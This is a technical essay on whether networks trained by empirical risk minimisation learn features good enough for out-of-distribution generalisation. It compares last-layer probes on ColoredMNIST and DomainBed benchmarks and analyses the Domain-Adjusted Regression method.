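# Does ordinary training already learn features good enough for out-of-distribution generalisation?

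## Features, last layers and what "sufficient" can mean

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to predict well on data that differ systematically from its training data. A tumour detector trained on slides from three hospitals needs this ability when a fourth hospital with different imaging equipment starts using it. Neural networks often lose much of their accuracy in such cases. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether the fault lies in the large part of the network that extracts information from the input or in the small final part that turns that information into a prediction.

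The ordinary way to train a network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n examples, each an input x_i with its label y_i, ERM looks for the model f that makes the average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

as small as possible, where the loss ℓ grows as the prediction gets worse. If the examples come from several places, ERM pools them and takes no account of which came from where.

A typical classification network has the form f(x) = w·Φ(x). Φ(x) stands for the features, or representation, which are the numbers the network computes in its last hidden layer. A ResNet-50, a common image network, computes 2,048 of them. The last layer, w, is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. ERM fits Φ and w together, but an experimenter can then freeze the features (hold Φ fixed), discard w, and fit a new last layer on whatever data seem appropriate.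 The refit is a logistic regression and takes minutes. Much of the evidence in this debate comes from some version of this procedure. Under it, information counts as missing if a linear classifier cannot recover it from the features, even if a more complex classifier could.

A domain is a data distribution, such as one hospital's slides or one camera's photographs. Domain generalisation means training on data from several source domains to predict well on an unseen target domain, from which no data are available, not even unlabelled inputs. This is possible only if something stays the same across domains. A core feature has the same relation to the label in every domain, whereas a spurious feature's relation to the label changes between domains.

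### The wrong-features explanation

The standard illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Here the animal's shape is the core feature and the landscape is the spurious one. Suppose pasture appears behind 80% of cows in one source domain and 90% in another. Pooled data show a strong link between cows and pasture but hide how it varies between domains, and that variation is a warning that the link may not hold elsewhere.

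By about 2020, a common explanation for failures on new domains was that ERM learns the wrong features, so the proposed remedies tried to learn better ones. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every source domain. Other methods penalised differences between the source domains' feature distributions. Nearly all of these methods retrained the whole network. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) later pointed out that this assumes the whole network is the problem.

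Oddly, the first numerical example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* involves no wrong features at all. A quantity X1 causes Y, and Y in turn causes X2:

Y = X1 + noise of variance σ²
X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

The variance of X1 is also σ², which equals 10 in one source domain and 20 in the other. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2. Least squares gives X1 the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X2 the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), which are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The only rule that holds in every domain puts weight 1 on X1 and 0 on X2. In a new domain where something sets X2 to a million, the least-squares prediction is above 900,000. X1 was available to the regression as an undistorted input, but the regression weighted its inputs badly, which in the terms of the later debate is a failure of the last layer.

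Before 2020 it was hard to tell whether the specialised methods helped in practice, because each paper used its own datasets, network sizes and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, therefore built a common test bench, DomainBed, with seven image datasets and fourteen algorithms, including plain ERM. For each domain in a dataset, they trained on the other domains and measured accuracy on the one left out. Each algorithm got the same random search over twenty settings, and they ran the entire study three times, for a total of 58,000 trained networks.

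With settings chosen by accuracy on held-out source data, ERM averaged 66.6% over the seven datasets and IRM 65.4%. The best average, 67.5%, went to CORAL, a method that matches the means and covariances of the features across source domains. No improvement over ERM was statistically significant. Replacing a small network (ResNet-18) with a larger one (ResNet-50) raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's gain over ERM.

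Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point, although in their own tables CORAL reached 65.0% and ERM 63.2% when they chose settings by hiding one source domain at a time. They acknowledge that such a negative claim holds only for the setup behind it, and that most of the rival algorithms can imitate ERM by turning their penalty down to zero. Still, the finding was awkward both for a field that had spent years on replacements for ERM and for theory. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) tested whether the classical theory of domain adaptation accounts for how well ERM does on unseen domains, and found no tight fit on three datasets.

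DomainBed scores whole networks, which limits what its results can show about features. ERM scores 46.1% on photographs of wild animals from unseen camera locations, which could result from poor features or from excellent features with a badly fitted last layer. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried to separate the two in 2022 and concluded that ERM features may already be good enough. Within weeks, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) countered in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* that these features are "not rich enough" for tumour detection at an unseen hospital. The disagreement has not been fully settled. In September 2026, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues still described last-layer remedies as remarkably effective but sometimes insufficient in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*.

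The two groups of 2022 ran different tests, which is part of the trouble. Both froze ERM features and fitted a new last layer, but on different data.

### Four ways to test frozen features

Zhang and colleagues used a source-only classifier, which is a new last layer trained on source data alone. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the network. This suits domain generalisation proper, where a model is deployed at, say, a hospital that has supplied no data in advance. The last layer that ERM learns is already a source-only classifier. Others are fitted to the same data with a different rule, such as the IRM penalty, so a poor score may be due to the rule as much as to the features.

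As a diagnostic, Rosenfeld and colleagues used an oracle probe, which fits the last layer on labelled data from the source and target domains together. They call this "cheating" because domain generalisation forbids using any target data. The probe trains on other images from the target domain, not on the test images. A high score shows that a single linear classifier can work well on all the domains, whether or not anyone could have found it without target labels. The closest real situation is a developer who has labelled data from every site and wants one model for all of them.

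Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use balanced retraining, which refits the last layer on a small labelled set without the spurious correlation. For example, the set might have as many cows on sand as cows on grass, and the same for camels. The method doesn't need a separate target domain, but each example in the set needs a second label for the spurious feature, so someone has to know what that feature is. It suits a user who will meet the same kinds of image as in training but cares about the rare kinds. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples (such as cows on sand) where the model does worst.

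Finally, a target-only probe fits the last layer using only labelled target data. It represents adaptation, as when a new hospital labels some of its own slides and refits the last layer to get a model that only has to work at that hospital.

At least with unlimited data and last layers that minimise their error exactly, the target-only probe has the highest target accuracy, followed by the oracle probe and then the ordinary source-only classifier, with ties possible. No last layer can beat the target-only probe on the target, because that probe maximises target accuracy. The source-only classifier is at least as accurate as the oracle probe on the sources, so if it were also better on the target, it would have a lower combined error. That is impossible, because the oracle probe minimises the combined error. Features that pass with the oracle probe therefore also pass with the target-only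 probe, but the reverse need not hold. Balanced retraining has no fixed place in this order.

These distinctions are easy to confuse. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the experiment of Rosenfeld and colleagues as training the last layer on the target domain, but it used source and target data together. Rosenfeld and colleagues infer from their oracle result that a small amount of target data would be enough to refit the last layer with excellent results. The order just given implies that a good classifier for the target exists, but a few dozen labels may be too few to fit it on 2,048 features.

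The phrase "last-layer retraining" is also used loosely. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, use it for any refit of the last layer on held-out data, balanced or not, and reserve "deep feature reweighting" for refits on balanced data. The distinction matters because, in their experiments on four benchmarks, refitting brought no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set.

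### A worked example: ColoredMNIST

ColoredMNIST, a toy task from Arjovsky and colleagues, is simple enough that all four tests can be worked out by hand. It takes the handwritten digits of MNIST, labels 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, and then flips a random quarter of the labels. The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every domain. Each image is then coloured red or green, depending on the final label. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the target. Shape is the core feature, but colour, the spurious feature, predicts the label better in both source domains.

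Suppose training has produced features that cleanly encode both shape and colour. The two are independent given the label, so the best predictor adds their evidence in a weighted vote. The weight of each feature is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of examples in which it agrees with the label. A linear last layer can express this vote exactly. When shape and colour indicate different labels, the prediction follows the one with the larger weight.

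The weight of shape is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 whatever the data. The weight of colour depends on who is fitting the last layer:

- A source-only classifier sees colour agree with the label 85% of the time on average, which gives ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Colour wins, and target accuracy is 10%.
- An oracle probe with equal weight on the three domains sees agreement of (80 + 90 + 10)/3 = 60%, which gives 0.41. Shape wins, and target accuracy is 75%.
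- Balanced retraining uses data in which colour agrees half the time. Its weight is zero, so shape decides alone, again with 75%.
- A target-only probe sees agreement of 10%, for a weight of −2.20. Colour wins once more, this time in reverse: the classifier reads red as evidence for the label that red used to count against. Target accuracy is 90%.

Now suppose that training has produced features that encode colour but not shape. The source-only classifier still scores 10% on the target. The oracle probe can use only colour, which predicts the label correctly 60% of the time overall, so it learns to predict from colour and also scores 10% on the target. Colour doesn't predict the label in the balanced data, so balanced retraining gives chance accuracy, 50%. The target-only probe again learns to reverse colour and scores 90%.

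| What the features carry | Source-only classifier | Oracle probe | Balanced retraining | Target-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 10% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Colour only | 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the first row, one fixed set of features scores between 10% and 90% on the same target, depending only on the data used to train the last layer. A claim that these features do or do not "suffice" therefore means very little unless the test is specified.

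In the last column, a target-only probe scores 90% whether or not the network learned shape. It also scores higher on features that carry only the spurious colour than on features that carry only the core shape. This is not a defect for a hospital that wants good predictions on its own slides, because a reversed shortcut that works on those slides is useful there. But in this task, a high target-only score is no evidence that a network has learned the core feature. The oracle probe and balanced retraining do separate the first two rows, by 65 and 25 points.

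Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, offer a way to keep these cases apart. They split the target error into four parts: the error on the source domains, the extra error of a target-only probe, the further extra of an oracle probe, and whatever the actual classifier adds on top. Both of the first two rows have a target error of 90%. With shape and colour in the features, the split is 15, −5, 15 and 65 points, so most of the error belongs to the choice of last layer. With colour only, it is 15, −5, 80 and 0. Here the features admit no good common classifier, and nothing remains to blame on the last layer. (The −5 arises because colour is more reliable in the target, once reversed, than it was in the sources.)

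The oracle figure of 75% depends on weighting the domains equally, so two experimenters who probe the same features with different amounts of target data can get very different results. If the target supplies less than about 13% of the probe's data, colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time overall. The probe then uses colour to predict the label, and its accuracy on the target drops to 10%. If the target supplies more than 80%, the probe predicts the opposite of the label that colour suggests, and its accuracy on the target rises to 90%.

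The source-only figure of 10% also assumes an ordinary fit on pooled data. A rule that compares the two source domains could drop colour because its reliability changes from 80% to 90% between them, while that of shape stays the same. Such a rule could reach 75% without any target data, but only if the features encode shape as well as colour.

Real features also differ in scale, which the log-odds do not reflect. Holstege and colleagues show that the usual penalty on large weights favours directions along which the features vary more. A last layer may therefore rely on a widely varying spurious feature even when the core feature predicts better.

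In trained networks, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 17.1% accuracy on the target for ERM and 73.0% for a network that saw only greyscale images and so had to use shape. Zhang and colleagues got 27.3% and 72.1% in the same comparison. The ERM networks evidently follow colour most of the time, though not always. Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network reached 87.4% on the source domains, above the 85% that colour can give, so it had probably also memorised some of its training images.

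DomainBed offers a closer check, because it also hides the other two domains in turn. With the 10% domain hidden, ERM scores 10.0%, as expected from the arithmetic. With the 90% domain hidden, colour agreement in the sources is 80% and 10%, which averages 45%, so colour carries almost no weight. With the 80% domain hidden, the average is exactly 50%. ERM should therefore rely on shape in both cases, and it scores 71.7% and 72.9%. Its average over all three cases is 51.5%, which is close to chance only because it combines two scores above 70% with one of 10%.

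These scores show that ERM can learn shape when colour is of little use. They don't show whether it also learns shape when colour is the better predictor, as in the original task, and so don't settle whether a real network belongs in the first or second row of the table. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on their own variant of the coloured digits by fitting a last layer on balanced data. This layer predicted the core feature from the frozen features with close to the best possible accuracy, even for networks whose original worst-group accuracy was 0%. This suggests that real networks belong in the first row, at least on coloured digits.

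## The experiment behind the claim

Coloured digits are a toy problem, and a network that encodes their shape may still miss what matters in real pictures. In February 2022, Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the oracle probe on photographs, paintings and drawings. Their paper, which appeared later that year at a NeurIPS workshop on distribution shifts, mainly proposes Domain-Adjusted Regression, a new way of fitting the last layer. The experiment motivates this method because, if ERM features are already good enough, the last layer is the part worth improving.

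### Set-up and results

The experiment used four of DomainBed's seven datasets. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of objects. Office-Home has 65 kinds of household and office objects, shown in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. VLCS combines four photograph collections from different research teams and has five classes. DomainNet is far larger, with 345 classes in six styles that range from real photographs to quick drawings.

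For each dataset, they hid one domain at a time as the target and went through these steps:

1. Split every domain at random into 80% training images and 20% test images.
2. Take a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and fine-tune it (continue training its weights) by ERM on the source domains. Try five random settings and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out source data.
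3. Freeze the features and discard the last layer.
4. Fit a new last layer on the training images of all the domains, including the target.
5. Measure its accuracy on the target's test images.

With K classes, the last layer consists of K weight vectors w_1, …, w_K. Step 4 chooses them to minimise the average over all training images of

−log [ exp(w_y·Φ(x)) / Σ_k exp(w_k·Φ(x)) ]

where y is the correct class. Since Φ is fixed, this problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran it for 3,000 steps and used no validation set to decide when to stop. Tuning might have raised the probe's scores a little, so this shortcut probably works against their claim.

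The experiment compared the probe with two other models. One was standard ERM, trained without target data. The other was a whole network trained on all the domains, including the target, so it had the same data as the probe but could also adapt its features to that data.

The new last layer beat the best methods of the time by about 10 to 15 points and came close to full training on all domains, though it stayed about 5 points below on a few. The gain can't have been that large everywhere, since ordinary source-only last layers on these ERM features already score 96.7% on PACS photographs and 97.6% on one of the VLCS collections. There was much more to gain on Office-Home clip art (52.1%) and on DomainNet's infographics (17.9%) and quick drawings (12.6%).

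A weak baseline does not explain the gains, since the ERM accuracy, averaged over domains, is within two points of what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found on each of the four datasets. Using target data does not always produce such gains either. In the first release of DomainBed, choosing ERM's settings by accuracy on the target itself changed the averages on these datasets by between −0.4 and +1.4 points, far less than refitting the last layer with target labels did.

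The near parity with full training is harder to interpret. An average Office-Home domain leaves about 780 test images, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points at 65% accuracy. Results also vary when the whole training procedure is repeated. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that its own runs of the ResNet-50 ERM baseline reached 84.1% on PACS and 74.5% on VLCS, compared with published figures of 85.5% and 77.5%. Rosenfeld and colleagues averaged over three trials, which reduces the noise, but noise could still explain a two-point difference between the probe and full training, though not a ten-point one.

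### Fine-tuning or the number of features?

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the same probe on the ImageNet network without fine-tuning it on the source domains. This tested whether the number of features alone could explain the result, since a linear classifier with 2,048 inputs can separate a few thousand images in many ways. The network without fine-tuning has just as many features, but it did not reproduce the effect. They conclude that fine-tuning on the source domains is responsible, and that the number of features is not enough by itself.

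However, in an appendix to one version of the paper, they report that the probe on pretrained features "often still outperforms the ERM baseline by a large margin", though usually by less than the probe on fine-tuned features does. They call the pretrained features obviously insufficient only for DomainNet.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment exactly. The closest follow-up is in an appendix to *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), which proposes averaging the weights of many separately fine-tuned networks. The appendix hides the Art domain of Office-Home, freezes the features of a ResNet-50, and refits the last layer on 20% or 80% of Art. This is a target-only probe. The accuracies on Art are:

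| Frozen features | No Art labels | 20% of Art | 80% of Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | – | 61.2% | 74.4% |
| ERM on the three source domains | 62.9% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| Average of 20 ERM networks | 67.3% | 70.4% | 78.1% |

Refitting with 80% of Art raises the accuracy of ERM by 11.8 points, in line with the 10 to 15 points in the original experiment. But features never trained on Office-Home do equally well, within the margin of error. With 20% of Art, the ERM features are 6.8 points ahead of them. On this domain, it seems that most of the useful information was already there after ImageNet pretraining, and that fine-tuning on the sources made it easier to extract from few labels. If the same holds for other domains, a high probe score with plentiful target labels is largely due to pretraining.

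DomainNet looks like better evidence for the claim because the pretrained features fail there, but a linear probe can also fail when the information is present in the wrong form. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) compared two partly self-supervised networks with a fully supervised one. The partly self-supervised networks were 1 to 2 points behind when the whole network was fine-tuned, but 4 to 5 points behind when only a linear layer was trained. The information may also be in a different layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) studied pretrained vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, and found that the final layers degrade when the new data differ from the pretraining data, while intermediate layers hold up better. Fine-tuning on DomainNet's source domains may therefore have taught the network new things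 about drawings, or it may have moved existing information to where a linear classifier could use it. Which of these happened doesn't matter to someone who only wants to refit the last layer, but it affects what one can say ERM "learns".

The other control directly varies the number of features by narrowing the final feature layer. Accuracy mostly fell, though it rose in some cases. The probe still beat standard ERM, but by less as the layer became much narrower. So the effect doesn't require a very wide layer, though having one contributes to it. One plausible reason is that a narrow layer has room for little beyond the features needed to predict the source labels, so there is less for a new last layer to recover.

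Rosenfeld and colleagues reduced the number of pretrained features by random projection, and accuracy fell sharply. The comparison is uneven because a network trained with a narrow layer can learn which features to keep, whereas a random projection mixes useful and useless features without regard to the task. The drop is therefore weak evidence about what fine-tuning adds.

### What the authors conclude

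Rosenfeld and colleagues write in their title that ERM "may" already learn sufficient features. In the abstract they go slightly further, writing that the experiment "suggests that ERM already learns sufficient features" and that the current bottleneck is "robust regression", meaning the search for a last layer that still works when the distribution changes. They make this claim for many applications, not all, and note that sufficient features need not be semantic. A linear classifier might combine 2,048 numbers into the right answer even if none of them corresponds to anything a person would recognise, such as a wheel or an ear.

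Their claim that a small amount of target data is enough for excellent results is a prediction, because the probe used 80% of the target domain. Based on the image counts in *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), 80% of a PACS domain is between 1,336 labelled images (photographs) and 3,143 (sketches). On Office-Home, it averages about 3,100, or 48 per class. *Learning Generalizable Models via Disentangling Spurious and Enhancing Potential Correlations* (2024) gives a total of 586,575 images for DomainNet, so 80% of a domain averages about 78,000.

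Later results support a weaker version of the prediction. In the table above, using 20% of Art adds 5.1 points, less than half the gain from using 80%. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, fitted last layers on 10% of the target test data. For an ordinary supervised network, this raised accuracy from 79.4% to 86.8% on Camelyon17, a set of tissue scans from several hospitals, and worst-group accuracy from 28.7% to 35.6% on FMoW, a set of satellite images. A gain of about 7 points is useful for a refit that takes minutes, but 35.6% is not excellent. Both datasets are large, so 10% still means thousands of labels.

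### From a good last layer to one that source data can reveal

If the bottleneck is robust regression, a better fitting rule should find a good last layer, provided the source data contain enough information to identify one.

Suppose that some feature Φ_j is zero on every source image but informative on the target. A feature that responds to pencil strokes might behave like this if all the sources were photographs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight vector of class k is the average over training images of

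(p_k(x) − 1[y = k]) Φ(x)

where p_k(x) is the predicted probability of class k, and 1[y = k] is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. If Φ_j(x) is zero on all source images, the j-th entry of this gradient is always zero. Every possible weight for the pencil-stroke feature fits the source data equally well, so those data cannot favour one over another, whatever the fitting rule. The oracle probe can set the weight correctly because it has labelled sketches. Real features are rarely exactly zero on the sources, but if a feature hardly varies there, its weight is poorly determined for much the same reason.

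Rosenfeld and colleagues accept this limit in the theory behind their method. Their guarantees restrict how much new variation a target domain may introduce, and they call this restriction unavoidable because nobody can know how to use a kind of variation that never occurred in training. But the same limit applies to their reading of the experiment. Some of the 10 to 15 points may be out of reach for any method without target labels, and the oracle probe doesn't measure how many.

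Because the 80/20 split is random, the probe's test images come from the same domains as its training images. This makes it an ordinary in-distribution test for the last layer, and only the features are tested on a new domain. Hiding a further domain from both the features and the probe would have shown whether the refitted last layer generalises any better than the original one.

A single last layer can also contain what are in effect separate rules for separate domains. If cartoons and photographs activate largely different features, one weight vector can hold a rule for each. The appendix offers some evidence on this. The authors fitted the best linear classifier for each domain separately and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Without their method's adjustment, the averages were 0.78 to 0.86 on PACS, 0.59 to 0.69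 on Office-Home and 0.20 to 0.44 on VLCS. They take the low values to explain why a single linear classifier mostly does poorly on all domains at once. This is compatible with the good results of the oracle probe, which is also a single linear classifier. With so many features, several quite different directions can fit the same domain, so even when two domains' classifiers have low similarity, a third may still work on both.

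The target domain's share of the probe's training data also matters. If the probe is trained on all the PACS images pooled together, 17% of them come from the target when the target is photographs, and 39% when it is sketches. On ColoredMNIST, changing this share was enough to make the same features succeed instead of fail. It is unknown how sensitive the PACS results are to it.

The frozen-feature test is still used for a narrower purpose. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) fits linear classifiers with target labels on the frozen features of an image-generating model, to test how well the features transfer to plankton images from other places and times. Some of the plankton classes in the evaluation are missing from the source data. A last layer trained on the source data could not identify those classes, so the test measures how useful the features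 are when target labels are available, not how well a model generalises without them.

### Is full training a fair ceiling?

A network trained on all the domains can do everything the probe can, and it can also adapt its features to the target. With enough data and perfect optimisation, it should do at least as well as the probe. If the two then perform equally, that is strong evidence that the ERM features were missing little. The network's advantage is much less certain on Office-Home, where 48 target images per class may be too few for it to improve its features. DomainNet is a more demanding comparison because it has about 78,000 target training images per domain.

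Label errors also lower the highest accuracy a model can reach. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) found that two of the VLCS collections, LabelMe and SUN09, have much noisier labels than Caltech. The main cause is incomplete annotation. For example, a picture of a person in front of a car may be labelled only "person". PACS has the same kind of noise. No model can reliably predict an arbitrary choice between two objects in the same picture, so full training and the probe may score similarly partly because this limit applies to both.

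Insofar as the choice of label is not arbitrary, it creates a different problem. If one collection's annotators tended to prefer "person" to "car", a last layer trained on their labels can learn this preference. Its accuracy on that collection then rises, although it recognises people and cars no better than before. Some of the probe's gain on VLCS may come from this, and the experiment cannot separate that part from the rest.

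Full ERM training doesn't get the best possible accuracy out of a ResNet-50, either. The averaged network in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reached 78.1% on Art after its last layer was refit with 80% of the labels, against 74.7% for ordinary ERM features. The advantage must lie in the features, since the last layer had the same data in both cases. Averaging also helps without target labels. Averaging 60 networks gave a mean accuracy of 72.8% on Office-Home and 47.7% on DomainNet, compared with 66.5% and 40.9% for published ERM results. So the last layer may have been the larger bottleneck in 2022, but the features also limited accuracy.

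### Four benchmarks of everyday images

The experiment covers common objects and scenes, and the network had already learned from a million photographs of such things. It includes neither medical images nor Terra Incognita, DomainBed's wild-animal photographs, where each camera location has its own unchanging background. In DomainBed's first release, choosing settings with target data helped ERM more on Terra Incognita than on any other natural-image dataset, raising accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%.

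The four benchmarks also share a type of shift. Researchers distinguish diversity shift, where the target contains new kinds of input (such as sketches when the training data were photographs), from correlation shift, where familiar attributes change their relation to the label. According to earlier work that *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* cites, diversity shift dominates in all four, whereas correlation shift dominates in ColoredMNIST. The example of cows and camels, which first made people suspect ERM's features, is a case of correlation shift. The experiment's evidence against the wrong-features explanation therefore comes mostly from datasets where that explanation was least likely to apply.

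*Domain Generalization*, a 2025 paper, argues that ERM has been hard to beat mainly on datasets with covariate shift, where the inputs change between domains but the right label for a given input does not. Under posterior drift, the right label for the same input depends on the domain, and pooled ERM performs worse than a version that is also given domain information. An oracle probe would have the same problem, since a single last layer without that information can't predict different labels for the same features.

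*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) responds to the finding that ERM features are good enough. It argues that ERM may learn some useful features poorly when spurious features dominate the data. Methods that start from the ERM network can then hardly recover those useful features, so feature learning becomes the bottleneck for out-of-distribution generalisation.

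Shi and colleagues joined pairs of images, a handwritten digit and a small photograph. In training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 always with a plane, so either half was enough to predict the label. In the target data the pairing was random. A last layer fitted on target data could predict the digit from the supervised network's features with 97.7% accuracy, but the photograph with only 51.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained without labels, using self-supervised methods, reached 86.1% on the photographs, so the architecture was able to represent them. The supervised network could fit its training labels using the digits alone, and its features held almost no information about the photographs that a linear classifier could use.

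This result also shows that frozen features do not always score highly, which makes the high scores found by Rosenfeld and colleagues more informative. The reliability of the shortcut seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment by Shi and colleagues, models had to recognise the shape of coloured figures. When colour matched shape perfectly in training, supervised features scored 44.0% on shape after the refit, against an average of 82.7% for self-supervised ones. When the correlation was only 0.5, supervised features did about as well as self-supervised ones.

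## Training a better last layer without target data

If the last layer is the bottleneck, a better rule for fitting it to source data should recover a good part of the 10 to 15 points that the oracle probe gained. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose such a rule, Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), which, unlike the oracle probe, trains the last layer only on source data.

### How DARE works

IRM discards features whose relation to the label changes between domains. DARE instead assumes that every domain shows the same underlying quantities in a distorted form. It undoes the distortion in each source domain, then fits one classifier across all these domains.

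Let μ_e and Σ_e be the mean and covariance of the frozen features in source domain e. Multiplying the features by Σ_e^(-1/2) whitens them, which means that afterwards every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. DARE looks for the weight matrix β that minimises

Σ_e E_e[ ℓ(βᵀ Σ_e^(-1/2) x, y) ]

subject to the following constraint for every source domain e:

softmax(βᵀ Σ_e^(-1/2) μ_e) = (1/k, …, 1/k)

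Here x stands for the frozen features, ℓ is the logistic loss and k is the number of classes. The constraint requires the last layer to assign equal probability to every class when given a domain's mean feature vector.

The constraint is there because the target's mean is unknown. Complete whitening would subtract that mean, but the constraint keeps it from affecting the prediction, so it doesn't need to be subtracted. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried estimating the target's mean, and accuracy fell substantially because means vary a lot between domains. They estimate the target's whitening matrix by averaging those of the source domains. The relative squared error of this estimate was below 0.1 on eleven of the twelve domains they checked, and 0.217 on PACS sketches.

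An older method for linear classifiers, described in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), measures the target's covariance on unlabelled target data instead of guessing it. That paper warns against whitening source and target separately, because the two probably occupy different subspaces. DARE does whiten them separately, and in an ablation whitening improved accuracy in almost all cases. Rosenfeld and colleagues also mix 10% of the identity matrix (1% for DomainNet) into the covariance estimate, which may help because many source domains have fewer images than the 2,048 features, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix.

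### An example with two features

Suppose y = ε1 + ε2, where ε1 and ε2 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The network's features are x1 = ε1 and x2 = s·ε2, and the scale s is 1 in one source domain and 3 in the other. The correct weight on x2 is 1/s, so no single linear rule on the raw features is right in both domains.

Least squares on the pooled data gives x2 the weight 0.4. An invariant method such as IRM drops x2. DARE divides x2 by each source domain's own scale and recovers y = ε1 + ε2 exactly. In the target it has to guess 1/s, and the average of 1 and 1/3 is 2/3. If w is the weight on x2, the excess squared error in the target is (ws − 1)²:

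| Scale s in the target | Pooled least squares | Invariant rule | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1 | 9 |

DARE does best when the value it assumes for s is close to the true one. At s = 3 its error is higher than that of pooled least squares, even though one of the sources had exactly that scale, and at s = 6 it is far worse than dropping x2. With unlabelled target data, one could measure s, and the error would be zero.

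All the means are zero here, so the constraint has no effect. If ε2 had mean 1 in one of the sources, the constraint would force the weight on ε2 to zero, and DARE would become the invariant rule. If ε1 and ε2 both had mean 1 in that source, the best β that satisfied the constraint would be zero, and DARE would predict the same value for every input. A real domain could cause a similar problem by containing more examples of one class, since its mean then shifts in a direction useful for prediction.

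### The theory and its main assumption

Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse DARE under a simple model of the frozen features. Each domain e has hidden quantities ε with mean b_e, and the network's features are x = A_e ε, where the matrix A_e may differ between domains. The label depends on ε through the same rule β* in every domain. For two classes, y = 1 if β*ᵀε plus some noise is at least zero.

This model assumes that the features are already good, meaning that the network turns an image into a linear transformation of the quantities that determine the label, in the unseen domain as well as in the sources. The paper's justification for this assumption is its oracle experiment. The theorems therefore show what a last layer could do with good features, but they are not further evidence that ERM learns such features.

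The shared rule is a strong assumption too, and it fails on ColoredMNIST. When shape and colour are coded as +1 or −1 and whitened, least squares fitted in each source domain gives them weights of 0.42 and 0.54 in one domain and 0.36 and 0.74 in the other. Because colour has the larger weight in both, DARE with squared loss would follow colour and score 10% on the target, although the features are sufficient for 75%.

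The main theorem considers an adversary who sees the classifier and then picks the worst target domain. The adversary may change the domain's mean freely, up to a size bound ρ, and may distort the features without limit in directions where the source means already differ. In the remaining directions, the guessed whitening must be good enough for the true rule β* to beat a predictor that always outputs zero. In the example above, this restriction allows target scales up to about 3.6. A constant B also limits how much an error in the guess can mix the two kinds of direction.

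Under these restrictions, the theorem states that DARE is minimax, meaning that no other linear predictor has a smaller worst-case error. The worst case is

(1 + ρ²)(‖β*‖² + 2B‖β*_same‖‖β*_vary‖)

where β*_vary is the part of the rule in directions where the source means differ, and β*_same is the rest. This is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A predictor that always outputs zero has a worst case of (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖², which is the same as DARE's when B = 0. The proof acknowledges this and points out that DARE's error can approach the value but never reach it. When B is positive and both parts of the rule are non-zero, DARE's worst case is larger than that of the zero predictor, so the minimax claim appears to hold only for B = 0. DARE's practical value must then come from targets that are milder than the worst case.

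A further theorem gives the number of source domains DARE needs. If the domain means vary in r directions and the best worst-case rule ignores those directions, DARE finds this rule once it has been trained on r domains with independent means. With fewer domains, its extra error shrinks roughly as 1/√E, where E is the number of domains, if most of the variation lies in a few directions. Earlier analyses of invariant prediction gave guarantees only once the number of domains reached a threshold.

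With one domain hidden, PACS, Office-Home and VLCS each have only three source domains, and DomainNet has five. The constraint can rule out at most one direction per source, so it rules out no more than three or five of the 2,048.

### Results on identical features

Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted several kinds of last layer on the same frozen ERM features. Besides DARE and ordinary ERM, they tried "reweighted ERM", which gives every domain equal influence whatever its size, GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst source domain, and IRM. The average accuracies over each dataset's target domains are:

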